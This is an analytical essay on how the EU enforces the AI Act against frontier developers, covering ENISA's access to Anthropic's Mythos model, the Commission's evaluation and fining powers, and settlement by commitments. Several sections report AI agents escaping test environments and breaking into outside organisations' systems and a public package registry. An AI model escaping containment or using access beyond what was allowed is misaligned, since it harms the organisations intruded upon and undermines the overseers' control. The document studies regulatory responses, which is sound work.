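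The restriction to defensive use matters because ENISA helps European governments and institutions protect their networks and does not enforce the AI Act. By running Mythos on European software, its staff can learn where that software is weak and something about the model's abilities, but not how well Anthropic guards the model's weights or whether the risk assessment the company must give the AI Office is accurate.

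ENISA received defensive access by agreement, so The Next Web goes too far when it presents the agency's tests as one of the first clear examples of the AI Act working as designed. The Next Web cites Article 55, which lists the duties of providers. When Regnier announced the access, he credited "constructive engagement" with Anthropic and did not mention the Commission's own power under Article 92.

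Anthropic may have had an innocent reason for giving the access to ENISA. It built Glasswing for defenders, and a cybersecurity agency fits that description better than an enforcement office does. The choice also helps independence, because ENISA has no case against Anthropic to drop or fine to reduce. The staff who depend on the company's goodwill for continued access are therefore not the ones who would have to punish it.

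That separation covers only who uses the model. Commission officials flew to San Francisco, Commission spokespeople announced the results, and the AI Office, by its director's account, had also been in talks with Anthropic. The Commission was therefore asking a favour of a company it would soon be able to fine. Unless ENISA may share what it learns, the AI Office could end up with a political success and very little evidence. If ENISA may share everything, Anthropic has in effect opened the model to its regulator without a formal demand, and would have had good reason to bargain hard over scope.

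### Whether anything was traded

In their statements reported in the press, neither side mentions lighter supervision, a delayed investigation or any other favour in return for access. The promises on record are modest. Anthropic offered ENISA a place in Glasswing, subject to security conditions, and the Commission promised to keep negotiating and to use its powers if it had to. Anthropic declined to comment when the access came through. The lack of any mention of a trade is weak evidence that there wasn't one, because people who reach an unstated understanding don't announce it.

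Until August the Commission had no fines to waive in exchange for access, although it could have hinted at restraint afterwards. Article 92 never allowed it to demand defensive access, but the threat of an evaluation could still have helped it in the talks. Regnier's "if needed" left open the possibility that a voluntary arrangement would make a demand unnecessary. In one conceivable deal, ENISA would get defensive access and the AI Office would not insist on evaluating Mythos itself. Nobody has reported such a deal, but officials could easily arrive at the same result without anyone proposing it, if they felt that the Mythos problem was solved.

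The order of events fits several explanations. The invitation came nine weeks before the Commission's powers began and the access came after they had, as one would expect if the approaching deadline influenced Anthropic. But on 2 June, within days of inviting ENISA, the company announced that it was extending Glasswing to about 150 new organisations in more than 15 countries. Most of them presumably had no power over Anthropic, so it's quite possible that Anthropic would have invited ENISA anyway. OpenAI's offer, less than three weeks before Anthropic's, may also have made refusal more embarrassing. The delay that followed may have had causes unrelated to the AI Act, such as the American restrictions and the work of setting up secure access in Europe.

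OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model, on 3 September, and ENISA had it within about a week. Anthropic took more than three months to provide access. Both companies faced the same European law, so the law alone cannot explain the difference. Their circumstances also differed. The US order in June named only Anthropic's models, and ENISA had already received an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, according to Newman (2026), in *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model*. OpenAI could presumably build on that arrangement, while Anthropic and ENISA had to negotiate their first one.

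The Commission has not said whether pressure produced the agreement. According to The Next Web, the answer matters for the next model because a voluntary deal that takes five months sets a very different precedent from a regulator using its powers. Other developers may conclude that they can wait, particularly if they can delay until a newer version exists and then hand over the older one.

The American case is easier to examine because Anthropic published a list of commitments to the US government on the day Washington lifted its controls. They included early access to models and their safeguards before a broad release, staff to work alongside government testers, and a significant amount of computing power for government research. The company presented them as partly a continuation of existing work and did not say they were a condition for getting its models back. Given the timing, a sceptic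 can still ask whether they were. There is no comparable list for Europe, so a sceptic can point only to the timing of events.

The Commission's next actions are better evidence on leniency than the dates are. In October it asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about incidents in which their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. It had found their voluntary accounts insufficient, according to the Euronews report summarised in Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*. By December it was considering formal proceedings against both companies, according to Bloomberg's sources, as relayed by Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*. The Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

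So access does not seem to have given either company general protection. The Commission sent requests to both OpenAI, which had volunteered early, and Anthropic, which had held out for months. This is limited evidence, because the incidents were public and embarrassing, and a regulator could hardly have ignored them whatever it had promised. It also does not rule out the narrower bargain, since the Commission could pursue Anthropic over the break-ins and still never ask to evaluate Mythos. If the AI Office published whether it had considered an Article 92 evaluation of the model, and its reasons if it decided against one, outsiders could begin to tell whether it was setting priorities or returning a favour.

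## The Commission's powers since August 2026 and their first use

During most of the Mythos talks, the Commission could only make requests. It gained the power to give orders on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal demands about three weeks later. Because a regulator can trade away only the powers it has, this section describes what the Commission can order, what it must establish first, and how it treated Anthropic and OpenAI once it could act against them.

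### Documents first, then the model

The Commission's mildest power is to request information. Under Article 91 it can demand the technical documents that the Act obliges a provider to keep, and any other information it needs to check compliance. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline and warn of the fines for a false or incomplete answer. The Commission receives the company's own account, which it can compare with what the company has published or what a later incident reveals. It can't tell from documents alone how a model behaves.

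Article 92 lets the Commission test AI models, using its own staff or experts it appoints, after the AI Office consults the AI Board, a committee of member states' representatives. It can test models to check compliance or to investigate systemic risks, but in the Commission's published text of the article, only a compliance check has to wait for insufficient answers to a request for information. If the Commission was worried about Mythos's hacking abilities, it could have ordered an evaluation in August without first sending Anthropic any questions. Anthropic would probably have struggled to argue that the Act did not apply, because it was already offering Fable 5, built on the same model, worldwide.

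Virkkunen left room for restraint when she described these powers in June. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* quotes her as promising that information requests and, "where necessary", access to models would become mandatory.

The Commission's implementing regulation sets out the practical details. It entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Under Article 2, the Commission must adopt a decision that specifies the technical means of access, the conditions and the deadline. It may also set minimum standards for how fast the model answers and how many requests it can handle. These standards matter because some dangerous behaviour appears only once in hundreds of attempts, so a company could frustrate a test by serving the model slowly.

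The Commission may be given any access that the provider's own employees have, so a company can't easily offer it a restricted version while its engineers use a freer one. It can have the company switch off its logs, but only as far as the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation require. The access must also suit the purpose of the test, so a company could argue that a test of hacking skills doesn't need the weights, or that checking how the model responds to a request for help with a biological weapon doesn't need the source code. Anthropic and the Commission spent months arguing over the scope of ENISA's access. A compulsory evaluation could start the same argument, but the Commission would decide it, and the company would have to go to court if it disagreed.

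### Orders, fines and deadlines

Article 93(1) lets the Commission order a provider to meet its duties on documentation and copyright, or to appoint a representative in the EU if it is based elsewhere. The Commission can order the provider to reduce a systemic risk, but only if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about that risk. It can also order the provider to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it.

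The Commission's power to order risk reduction depends on an evaluation, so a quiet agreement to leave a model untested would do the public more harm. The Commission would also lose its clearest route to ordering the company to make that model safer. It could still threaten to order the model's withdrawal, because the European Commission's text of the article does not formally require an evaluation for that. But any measure must be "necessary and appropriate", and a court would want to see evidence before it let the Commission take a major product off the market.

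Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, the maximum fine is 3% of turnover or €15 million, whether a provider breaches the Act's duties, ignores an order, refuses access for an evaluation or gives a misleading answer to a request for information. A company therefore can't count on a smaller fine if it refuses an evaluation to hide a breach. An article in Lawfare, an American legal publication, gives a lower maximum for refusing information or access, which appears to be a mistake. The figure may come from Article 99(5), which sets a limit of 1% or €7.5 million for misleading national authorities and the bodies that certify AI systems, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded*.

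To fine a company, the Commission must find that the company acted intentionally or negligently, and it must weigh how serious the conduct was and how long it lasted. Article 101 also mentions periodic penalty payments, which regulators use to make each further day of refusal more expensive, but it lists only fines among the penalties the Commission may impose. A company that refused access might therefore pay only once for the whole refusal, and a long delay could benefit it considerably when developers replace their best models every few months. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase any fine.

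The Commission can use most of these powers without opening a case. Under Article 5 of its implementing regulation, it can request information, test models and order measures first, and it opens proceedings when it is considering a fine. It can also order interim measures before opening proceedings, including keeping a model off the market, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and enough evidence to conclude, at first sight, that the provider has broken the Act.

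Before it fines a company, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings. Article 7 gives the company at least 21 days to reply, in no more than 50 pages plus annexes. This minimum doesn't apply to requests for information, where the Commission sets the deadline in the request itself.

The regulation also sets time limits that make unspoken leniency less valuable to a company. The Commission has five years from the conduct to impose a fine. Each request for information, request for access or invitation to a structured dialogue restarts that period, normally up to a maximum of ten years. A company treated leniently in 2026 therefore has no assurance about 2030 unless it has something in writing. The Commission can also delay a decision for a long time without losing its power to fine, so a delay of a few months is weak evidence of leniency.

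### The requests of August

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, two weeks after the procedural rules took effect. Virkkunen confirmed them in an interview, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). The Commission did not identify the recipients.

The requests to developers of the most advanced models covered how they secure their models, use outside testers and monitor models after release. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) adds that the Commission separately pressed providers that had not published summaries of their training data. By October the Commission had sent more than 30 requests, according to *EU vows AI rules will protect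 Europeans. Will they?*, an AFP report in The New Indian Express. The French version, *L'Europe peut-elle vraiment protéger ses citoyens des dérives de l'IA?* on Boursorama, names Anthropic and OpenAI among the recipients. Regnier said the rules had already made providers hand over information, but he declined to give details.

Virkkunen also said, according to Nemko Digital, that the office had not written to everyone because the Commission had already held close dialogue with some developers in recent months. This is the plainest official statement so far that cooperation earns a company lighter treatment. Such treatment is easy to defend, since a regulator with few staff shouldn't demand documents it already has.

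Dialogue has a drawback, however, because Article 101 clearly penalises a misleading answer to a formal request but less clearly covers a misleading remark in an informal meeting. A company that stays in dialogue may therefore face less legal risk for telling the office the same things. That could make its engineers more candid, which is the argument for dialogue, or make its lawyers less careful about what they leave out. The Commission did not name the companies it had spared, so outsiders can't check which of these happened.

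### The questions about the summer's intrusions

The Financial Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reports that by 31 July, two days before its new powers began, the Commission was in talks with OpenAI about the Hugging Face break-in and with Anthropic, whose models had got into the systems of three outside organisations during tests.

Outlets disagree about when the talks turned into formal demands. On 14 October Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating the two companies. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) summarises the article as saying that the AI Office had sent them requests for information after judging their voluntary documents insufficient. Bot Mutiny says Virkkunen disclosed this in a speech in Dublin, but Constantin notes that she named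 no company there. Bloomberg's sources also said that the Commission approached both firms in October about the intrusions. According to ECO, however, Virkkunen said in Lisbon in November that companies had already answered a general request, and that specific questions had then gone to OpenAI and Anthropic "last Friday", 6 November.

The most likely explanation for the conflicting reports is that each company received two formal requests, the number given in KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*, and that the second went out on 6 November. The date of the first is less certain. OpenAI and Anthropic may have received it on 24 August with the other developers, in which case the press connected it with the intrusions only in October. Or they may have been among the companies that the office did not send requests to in August because it was already talking to them, and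 received one only when their voluntary documents proved inadequate. This would fit the Euronews and Bloomberg reports better. But Virkkunen told the scientific panel on 9 October that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world, and it would have been odd to leave out these two.

According to the European Commission's *AI scientific panel*, the panel held that meeting specially to discuss models escaping their developers' control and whether people can still monitor what the newest models are doing. The discussion also matters legally, because a formal alert from the panel is one of the triggers for an evaluation.

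The November questions were more pointed than the August ones. The Commission asked how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had since changed in their risk assessments and security. According to a report by the news site Rapporteur, summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor. Virkkunen said in Lisbon that information requests are always the first step and that the Commission could also open investigations.

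KultureGeek, a small French technology site, dates the replies to 24 November. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open the formal proceedings that month but might wait until January. A spokesperson said it had so far "only sent requests for information". Euronews's word "investigating" was therefore accurate in the ordinary sense, but the Commission had not opened a case in the sense of Article 5 or fined either company.

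Some people outside the Commission thought this was too slow. In an open letter that Uuk describes, three think tanks, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell urged EU leaders to escalate through all the enforcement steps, from information requests to evaluations, market removal and fines. They also argued that the most demanding duties rely on what providers declare about themselves, and that Europe needs the capacity to check those declarations. The second point seems stronger to me. Two rounds of questions about incidents that the companies may not fully understand will produce better-organised self-reports, but not independent evidence.

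### Whether the Act covers models still in testing

A formal case would face the objection that the intrusions happened during tests. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development of AI models before they reach the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. Article 3's definition of a general-purpose model has a similar exclusion. Constantin writes that lawyers told reporters this puts the incidents outside the Act's scope. Four members of the European Parliament, including Benifei, who negotiated the Act, agree that the current rules do "not apply to the research, testing or development phase" and want the gap closed.

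The Commission relies on Article 55, which requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce risks from a model's development as well as from its sale and use. It told Soares that these duties apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with the main training run. Regnier gave AFP a narrower reading, saying the Act can be enforced from the testing phase if a provider suffers a loss of control that affects the EU's internal market. On that reading, the answer to the November question about which incidents had affected Europe would also help establish whether the Commission had a case.

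The companies could point out that Article 55 binds only providers of general-purpose models, and that the Act's definition of such models excludes those still in testing. The Commission could answer that the reference to development would then mean very little. The companies might reply that the reference still makes a developer answer for how it developed any model it releases. But on that reading, a company that never released a model would never owe the duty, however dangerous its tests were.

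The exception for real-world testing doesn't settle the matter either. The Act defines such testing as a deliberate trial of a system outside the laboratory, and neither company meant its agents to attack anyone. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that there is no clear consensus on models still in testing, because the Act is product legislation built around placing things on the market. He compared the problem with EU product liability law, where manufacturers can argue that a product left their control against their will. The question is then whether a company need only say it didn't want this to happen, or whether regulators should look at what it did to prevent it.

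The Commission seems to be moving towards the latter. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Such a case would concern the company's precautions before the test, and would not depend on treating the escape as a kind of real-world trial.

The Commission's position is also stronger for models that were already on sale. The Next Web reported that one of the two OpenAI models involved was Sol, the company's flagship. If Sol was available in Europe by then, OpenAI could hardly describe its tests of the model as pre-market activity. Both companies have also signed the code of practice, which commits them to report serious incidents and reassess risks afterward. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, suggested to Soares that the office should check whether they kept those commitments. The Commission could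 then judge the companies by a standard they accepted, although a voluntary code can't extend the Act to models that the Act excludes.

Even if the Commission wins the argument, some of its tools fit badly. It can't withdraw a model that nobody is selling. Pandit also points out that a provider can say it has fixed the problem, or has shut the model down and now uses another. He would like regulators to spell out what they might require, such as cutting off a model's internet access until its developer fixes the safety problem.

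Timing could also be an obstacle to a fine. Both companies disclosed the intrusions before 2 August, when the Commission's powers began. The duties had already applied for a year, but a company would probably object to being fined for conduct from a period when nobody could impose a fine. The requests for information partly avoid both problems, because a misleading answer in November would be a new breach, committed after the powers began and outside any test.

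Stan (2026) writes in *The EU can now inspect AI models* that the Commission can evaluate models before release, but if the exemption covers them, a company can refuse and wait for a court. The less sure the Commission is that it could win in court, the more it has to gain from voluntary early access, and the more tempted it may be to offer leniency elsewhere in return.

### Whether access bought milder treatment

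The Commission sent its November questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about two months after ENISA had received both companies' models, which is evidence against the idea that providing access had given either company immunity. The Commission's treatment of Google also suggests this. Google said in September that a Gemini model had accessed the systems of three companies during a test, but Virkkunen named only OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients of the questions, while acknowledging that other companies had had incidents. The reason may be that Google disclosed its incident later, and the Commission may have written to Google without saying so. Even so, giving ENISA their models did not lead the Commission to question OpenAI and Anthropic last.

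Milder treatment is much harder to rule out. The Commission may have kept the two companies in informal dialogue for longer than it otherwise would have. It could still limit its cases to the intrusions, accept promises under Article 93(3) instead of finding an infringement, or set a low fine. The spokesperson's statement that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" implies that, four months after its powers began, it had not formally demanded access to either company's models over these incidents. That is consistent with an understanding that ENISA's access was enough, but equally consistent with the order of steps in Article 92. The Commission would need to judge the companies' replies insufficient before ordering a compliance check, and it had only just received them.

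Other motives could produce the same restraint. An EU official told AFP that the bloc might hesitate to use its full powers against American firms, because Europe depends on their technology. A cautious lawyer might also advise waiting until the office had a case that didn't depend on the research exemption.

An earlier incident may be a better test of the Commission's leniency than the summer's intrusions. In May OpenAI's models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software packages. According to Soares, the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to submit a report that the Act required. The Commission has said that it would treat signatories' shortfalls before August as good faith, so it may have an announced reason not to pursue this one. But that promise seems meant for honest delays, and failing to report a serious incident is hardly that. If the Commission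 opens a case against OpenAI and leaves out the missing report, it should say whether the reason was the first-year promise, the research exemption or something else.

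## Closing a case in return for promises: TikTok, AliExpress and the AI Act

The Commission can close some cases without a fine by issuing a commitment decision, which makes a company's promises binding. Article 93(3) of the AI Act extends this method to the most capable AI models, so a case against OpenAI or Anthropic could end this way. The Commission has apparently not used that article yet, but it has closed cases against online platforms in much the same way since 2024.

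The method comes from competition law. *Judicial Application of Commitment Decisions* describes how the Commission used to suspend a case informally once a company agreed to change its conduct, as it did with IBM. The practice was obscure because the Commission published few decisions. Regulation 1/2003 made it a formal procedure. The Commission sets out its concerns in a preliminary assessment, the company offers commitments that meet them, and the Commission may make them binding and conclude that it has no further grounds for action.

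### TikTok Lite

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the systemic risks they create, much as the AI Act does for the most capable models. These platforms must also send the Commission a risk assessment before launching a feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks.

In April 2024 TikTok launched a separate app, TikTok Lite, in France and Spain. Its rewards programme gave users points for watching videos, liking posts and inviting friends. According to the European Commission's *TikTok commits to permanently withdraw TikTok Lite Rewards programme from the EU* (2024), TikTok had not sent the required assessment, and officials worried that the programme was addictive, particularly for children. On 22 April the Commission opened proceedings and warned that it intended to suspend the programme. By 24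 April TikTok had suspended it voluntarily. On 5 August the Commission made binding TikTok's commitments to withdraw the programme from the EU permanently and not to launch another that got round the withdrawal. It then closed the case, 105 days after opening it, but kept a broader investigation of TikTok open.

This was a good case to settle because anyone with a phone could check whether the programme had come back, and the Commission had threatened a specific penalty before it started bargaining. But TikTok gave up only a programme it had already switched off, and it paid nothing for launching without the assessment. The Commission also never had to decide whether the programme was addictive, so a company planning a similar design learned only that officials had been "concerned" about this one.

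### AliExpress

The Commission opened proceedings against AliExpress, the online marketplace owned by China's Alibaba, on 14 March 2024. On 18 June 2025 it settled part of the case and pursued the rest. The European Commission's *Commission makes AliExpress’ commitments under the Digital Services Act binding* (2025) lists the promises, which last five years. Among other things, AliExpress agreed to:

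- have a specialised outside firm help look for "hidden links", which are fake listings used to sell illegal goods, usually counterfeits;
- check the authorisations and health claims of people selling food supplements;
- let anyone report illegal content and appeal against its moderation decisions, even without an account;
- label advertisements and keep a searchable archive of them;
- verify its sellers' identities more strictly;
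- give eligible researchers automated access to public data.

An internal team at AliExpress has to check that the company keeps these promises. AliExpress must also report regularly to an independent Monitoring Trustee. The trustee was to give the Commission its view in November 2025, after the first and second years, and whenever something looked wrong.

On the day it accepted the promises, the Commission also issued preliminary findings that AliExpress had broken its duty to assess and reduce the risk of illegal products, according to the announcement reproduced in PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission accepts commitments offered by AliExpress under the Digital Services Act*. The Commission's preliminary view was that AliExpress had failed to take into account how few resources it devoted to moderation, had not properly enforced its penalties against traders who repeatedly posted illegal content,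 and had run detection systems that malicious traders could manipulate.

The European Commission still fined AliExpress for those failures, announcing a €550 million penalty on 20 July 2026 (European Commission, *Commission fines AliExpress €550 million for breaching the Digital Services Act*, 2026). It was the largest fine under the DSA so far (Jahangir, *EU Turns to Online Marketplaces After Record AliExpress Fine*, 2026). The company had until 20 October to submit a plan for fixing the problems.

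AliExpress complained that the fine did not reflect its "significant, proactive enhancements", according to Fortune (2026). But the Dutch regulator ACM (2026) says the Commission imposed the fine because the platform had taken no appropriate measures since the preliminary findings. The infringements ran until at least June 2025, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026), so improvements made after the settlement may have had little effect on the fine. The Commission reduced the fine somewhat because the DSA was new, and a developer fined early under the AI Act could ask for the same reduction.

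The Commission fined AliExpress over the more serious charge even though the company had promised to open its data to researchers. A regulator that wants access can apparently settle the points a company is willing to fix and still pursue the case it cares about most.

The settled part still has weaknesses. Chapman (2025), in *Lessons From AliExpress' Binding Commitments Under EU's Digital Services Act*, points out that the published commitments do not define "systemic risk" or "publicly available data", so AliExpress could read these terms narrowly and turn away legitimate researchers. He also wants measurable targets and outside verification. The trustee provides some outside verification but relies heavily on what AliExpress reports. BEUC, a European consumer organisation, likewise said in *Consumers welcome Commission action on AliExpress* (2025) that it was very important for the Commission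 to monitor whether the company kept its promises. American prosecutors faced the same problem with Boeing, which they accused in 2024 of breaking the terms of a 2021 settlement.

### What Article 93(3) covers

Article 93(3) of the AI Act is narrower than the platform rule. A company can offer commitments only during a structured dialogue, which it cannot insist on, and the Commission may refuse even a good offer.

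Under Article 93(3), the offer must also consist of "mitigation measures to address a systemic risk at Union level". Commitments under Article 71 of the DSA can cover almost anything, because their purpose is "to ensure compliance with the relevant provisions" of that law (reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 4 (Art. 49 — 88)*). Much of what AliExpress promised about advertising or appeals would have no equivalent under Article 93(3). A developer that had not published a summary of its training data could not settle the matter this way, because a late summary does not reduce a systemic risk. OpenAI probably could not settle its failure to report the RubyGems incident either.

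EU lawmakers wrote a broader rule when they amended the AI Act in 2026. The new Article 75b (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 75b AI Act Commitments*) lets a company under investigation offer commitments "to ensure compliance", as the DSA does, and requires the AI Office to reject inadequate ones in a reasoned decision. But it applies to AI systems rather than models. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (2026), the office supervises systems whose maker, or another company in its group, also developed the underlying model, as well as systems built into very large platforms. ChatGPT is presumably a system of the first kind. Lawmakers did not change Article 93(3), which covers models. A court might take that as a sign that they wanted a narrower rule for models, although they may simply not have thought about it.

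Under Article 93(3), the Commission could accept a company's promise to reduce a systemic risk before it has tested anything. It can order the company to reduce such a risk only after an evaluation has raised a serious concern, but Article 93(3) sets no such condition for accepting a promise. This saves time when a company already knows what went wrong, but the Commission could also close a case by accepting a remedy for a risk that nobody outside the company had measured.

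A broken promise may also be harder to punish under the AI Act than under the DSA. The Commission said that if TikTok or AliExpress broke its commitments, it would immediately be in breach of the DSA and could be fined. Article 101 of the AI Act lists four grounds for a fine, and none of them mentions a broken commitment. The Commission could argue that the company had failed to comply with "a measure requested under Article 93", and its own implementing regulation supports this by referring to "measures requested pursuant to Article 93(3)". The company could answer that it had volunteered the measure, not been asked for it. If the company won that argument, the Commission could still reopen the original case and fine it for the original conduct, but its ability to enforce the commitment might then depend on how strong that case was.

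### Whether a company could offer access

Suppose that OpenAI wanted to settle a case over the summer's intrusions. It might offer to run its agents only on machines without an internet connection, which is plainly a mitigation measure. It might also offer to let the AI Office test each new model, but testing a model does not make it safer. Article 92 already obliges the company to open its models when the Commission orders an evaluation, so the Commission would be closing the case in return for access it could demand anyway.

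The offer would be stronger if OpenAI promised not to release a model until the office had tested it and OpenAI had fixed the problems the office found. Access would then be part of a procedure that reduces risk. The promise would also give the Commission something it may not be able to order, because its power over unreleased models is uncertain.

Offensive hacking is one of the systemic risks in the Commission's guidance, and giving defenders a model before attackers can use something similar reduces that risk. A company could therefore present a scheme like Project Glasswing, with ENISA and European hospitals included, as a mitigation measure under the AI Act. The Commission would gain a form of access for defenders that it has no power to order.

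That makes defensive access the most realistic form of the trade, and also the most worrying. European governments badly wanted Mythos, so officials would be tempted to accept access to a model as the remedy for an unrelated failure. If models escaped from their test environments because the developer had not isolated them, letting ENISA use one of those models to repair hospital software would not prevent another escape. The Commission should accept access only where it addresses the risk that the case is about. Article 93(3) seems to require this, because it refers to measures that "address" a systemic risk.

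The route also has a gap where companies and officials are most likely to discuss access. Article 92(7) provides for a separate structured dialogue before the Commission requests access, in which the AI Office can ask about internal testing and safeguards. Article 93(3) covers only promises made in the dialogue about measures, so anything a company promises in the access dialogue remains informal unless the office moves the discussion to the dialogue about measures.

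### Who can object to the bargain

Article 6 of the Commission's implementing regulation lets the Commission reopen a case if the measures prove ineffective, even when the company has kept its promises, so companies get only limited certainty. The list of grounds for reopening begins with "including", so there may be others. AliExpress's settlement lists only three grounds, and ineffective measures are not among them. The wider list makes sense for AI, where a promise about one model may mean little after the next update.

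The company still benefits as time passes, however, because the five-year limit for fines keeps running after a case is closed. A five-year commitment like AliExpress's could therefore expire at about the same time as the Commission's power to fine it for the original conduct. The Commission can avoid this by sending a request for information during those years, which restarts the period.

Outsiders have fewer protections. A downstream provider (a company that builds its own AI system on somebody else's model) can complain to the Commission that the model's developer has broken the rules. The Commission opened a channel for these complaints on 31 July (European Commission, *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models*, 2026). If a complaint led to proceedings, the Commission must hear the complainant before closing them. A company that suffered a break-in does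 not have this right unless it also builds on the model and complained. It is also unclear whether the right covers a commitment decision that the Commission adopts before opening proceedings, when the developer would most like to settle.

In competition cases, Regulation 1/2003 requires the Commission to publish a summary of the case and the proposed commitments, and to give interested parties at least a month to comment, before it makes the commitments binding. Neither Article 93 of the AI Act nor the implementing regulation requires this. The Commission could still consult voluntarily, and a public comment period would probably be the least burdensome safeguard against a bad trade.

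People who dislike a commitment decision can also go to court, and two competition cases give an idea of how that would go. In *Alrosa* (C-441/07 P), the Commission had accepted a promise by De Beers, the world's largest producer of rough diamonds, to stop buying from Alrosa, the second largest. Alrosa, which had not made the promise, lost a major customer and sued. The General Court annulled the decision as disproportionate, but the Court of Justice reversed that judgment in 2010. It ruled that the Commission need only check that the promises meet its concerns and that the company has not offered something less burdensome that would work equally well. The Commission does not have to look for milder solutions itself, and judges should intervene only if it has made a manifest error. The Court also accepted that a company may promise more than the Commission could have ordered, in return for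 avoiding a finding of infringement and a possible fine.

That reasoning would help the Commission defend a promise of access that it had no power to demand, but only if the promise related to the risk. The judges would still check whether the commitments met the Commission's concerns.

Ten years later, *Canal+* (C-132/19 P) concerned a promise by the film studio Paramount to stop honouring licence clauses that kept broadcasters within national borders. The French broadcaster Canal+ had such a clause in its contract and had promised nothing. The Court of Justice annulled the decision that made Paramount's promise binding because the Commission had not properly protected the contractual rights of third parties. A commitment may not empty those rights of their substance. The General Court had thought Canal+ could go to a national court instead, but the Court of Justice disagreed because a national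 judge could not order Paramount to break a binding promise.

AI companies' promises could easily cause the same problem. If a developer agreed to restrict a model to vetted users, a European company that had paid for access and built a product on the model could lose both. A promise to let inspectors into a data centre would affect the cloud company that owns the machines. After *Canal+*, the Commission would have to consider these other companies' contracts before accepting such promises.

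These rulings protect businesses with something specific to lose, such as a contract. A member of the public who thinks the Commission accepted too little from the company has no contract to rely on. To challenge a decision addressed to someone else, a person normally has to show that it affects them directly and individually, which few campaign groups could do, and the company has little reason to sue over a decision it asked for.

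### Whether a private promise would bind the Commission

Suppose nobody adopts a decision, but a senior official tells a developer that if ENISA gets the new model early, the AI Office will never fine the company over its test procedures. The company provides the model, and two years later the Commission opens a case anyway.

The company's best argument would be legitimate expectations, the principle that an EU institution should not disappoint someone who reasonably relied on its assurances. The courts require those assurances to be precise, unconditional and consistent, to come from an authorised source and to comply with the law. The promise in this example is precise enough, but it would probably fail the other tests. An official in the AI Office cannot decide on the Commission's behalf that there are no grounds for action. In *Schenker* (2013), a case about Austrian freight companies,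 the Court of Justice ruled that a national competition authority could not create a legitimate expectation that conduct complied with EU law, because it had no power to decide that.

Even if the commissioners approved a promise not to enforce, it would face legal difficulties. The AI Act gives them one way to close a case in return for a company's promises, with conditions that a private deal would evade. A recital in the Act, reproduced by Springlex, also makes supervising model developers the Commission's job. That job includes setting priorities, so the Commission can lawfully decide not to pursue a particular breach this year. But by promising never to act, whatever it later learned, it would give up a judgment that it has a duty to make. A company with good lawyers would struggle to argue that it had reasonably relied on such a promise.

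The result is less clear for a narrow promise about known facts. If the Commission wrote that it had examined one incident and did not intend to pursue it, a court might well hold the Commission to that unless something changed. In the 1990s the Commission reopened its case against Schöller, a German ice-cream maker, after telling the company by letter that it was closing the file. The court allowed this because new competitors had since run into obstacles in the market. Even if such a letter didn't prevent a fine, the Court of Justice could reduce the fine because of it.

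The Commission can bind itself more firmly when it announces a policy to everyone. Under its leniency programme for cartels, the first company to reveal a secret cartel can escape a fine entirely, and the Commission's notice acknowledges that companies may rely on this. The programme trades immunity from fines for information, and few people object because the terms are public and any cartel member can use them. The Commission also still establishes that the cartel broke the law. The first-year leniency for signatories of the AI code of practice is more like this programme than a private deal.

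A regulator's promise not to enforce could work in practice even if the company could not rely on it in court. Officials can keep the promise by not opening a case, and outsiders would find it very hard to force them to open one or to get the promise overturned. It would last as long as the officials who made it stayed in their posts and wanted to honour it. This gives the company a reason to keep those officials happy, and gives the officials a reason to keep quiet.

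### Speed against a public finding

The usual argument for settling is that it is faster. The platform cases support this only in part:

| Case | Opened | Decided | Time | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok Lite rewards | April 2024 | August 2024 | 3½ months | Commitments |
| AliExpress, settled points | March 2024 | June 2025 | 15 months | Commitments |
| TikTok advertising archive | February 2024 | December 2025 | 22 months | Commitments |
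| X, transparency and research data | December 2023 | December 2025 | 24 months | Breach, €120 million fine |
| AliExpress, illegal products | March 2024 | July 2026 | 28 months | Breach, €550 million fine |

Settled cases ended sooner, but companies presumably settle the easier ones. The TikTok Lite case ended quickly partly because the programme had already stopped. In the advertising case, TikTok had between two and 12 months to carry out its promises, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission accepts TikTok’s commitments on advertising transparency under the Digital Services Act*. X lost its case at about the same time, and the Commission accepted its compliance plan on 16 July 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026). So TikTok's users may not have seen changes much earlier than X's.

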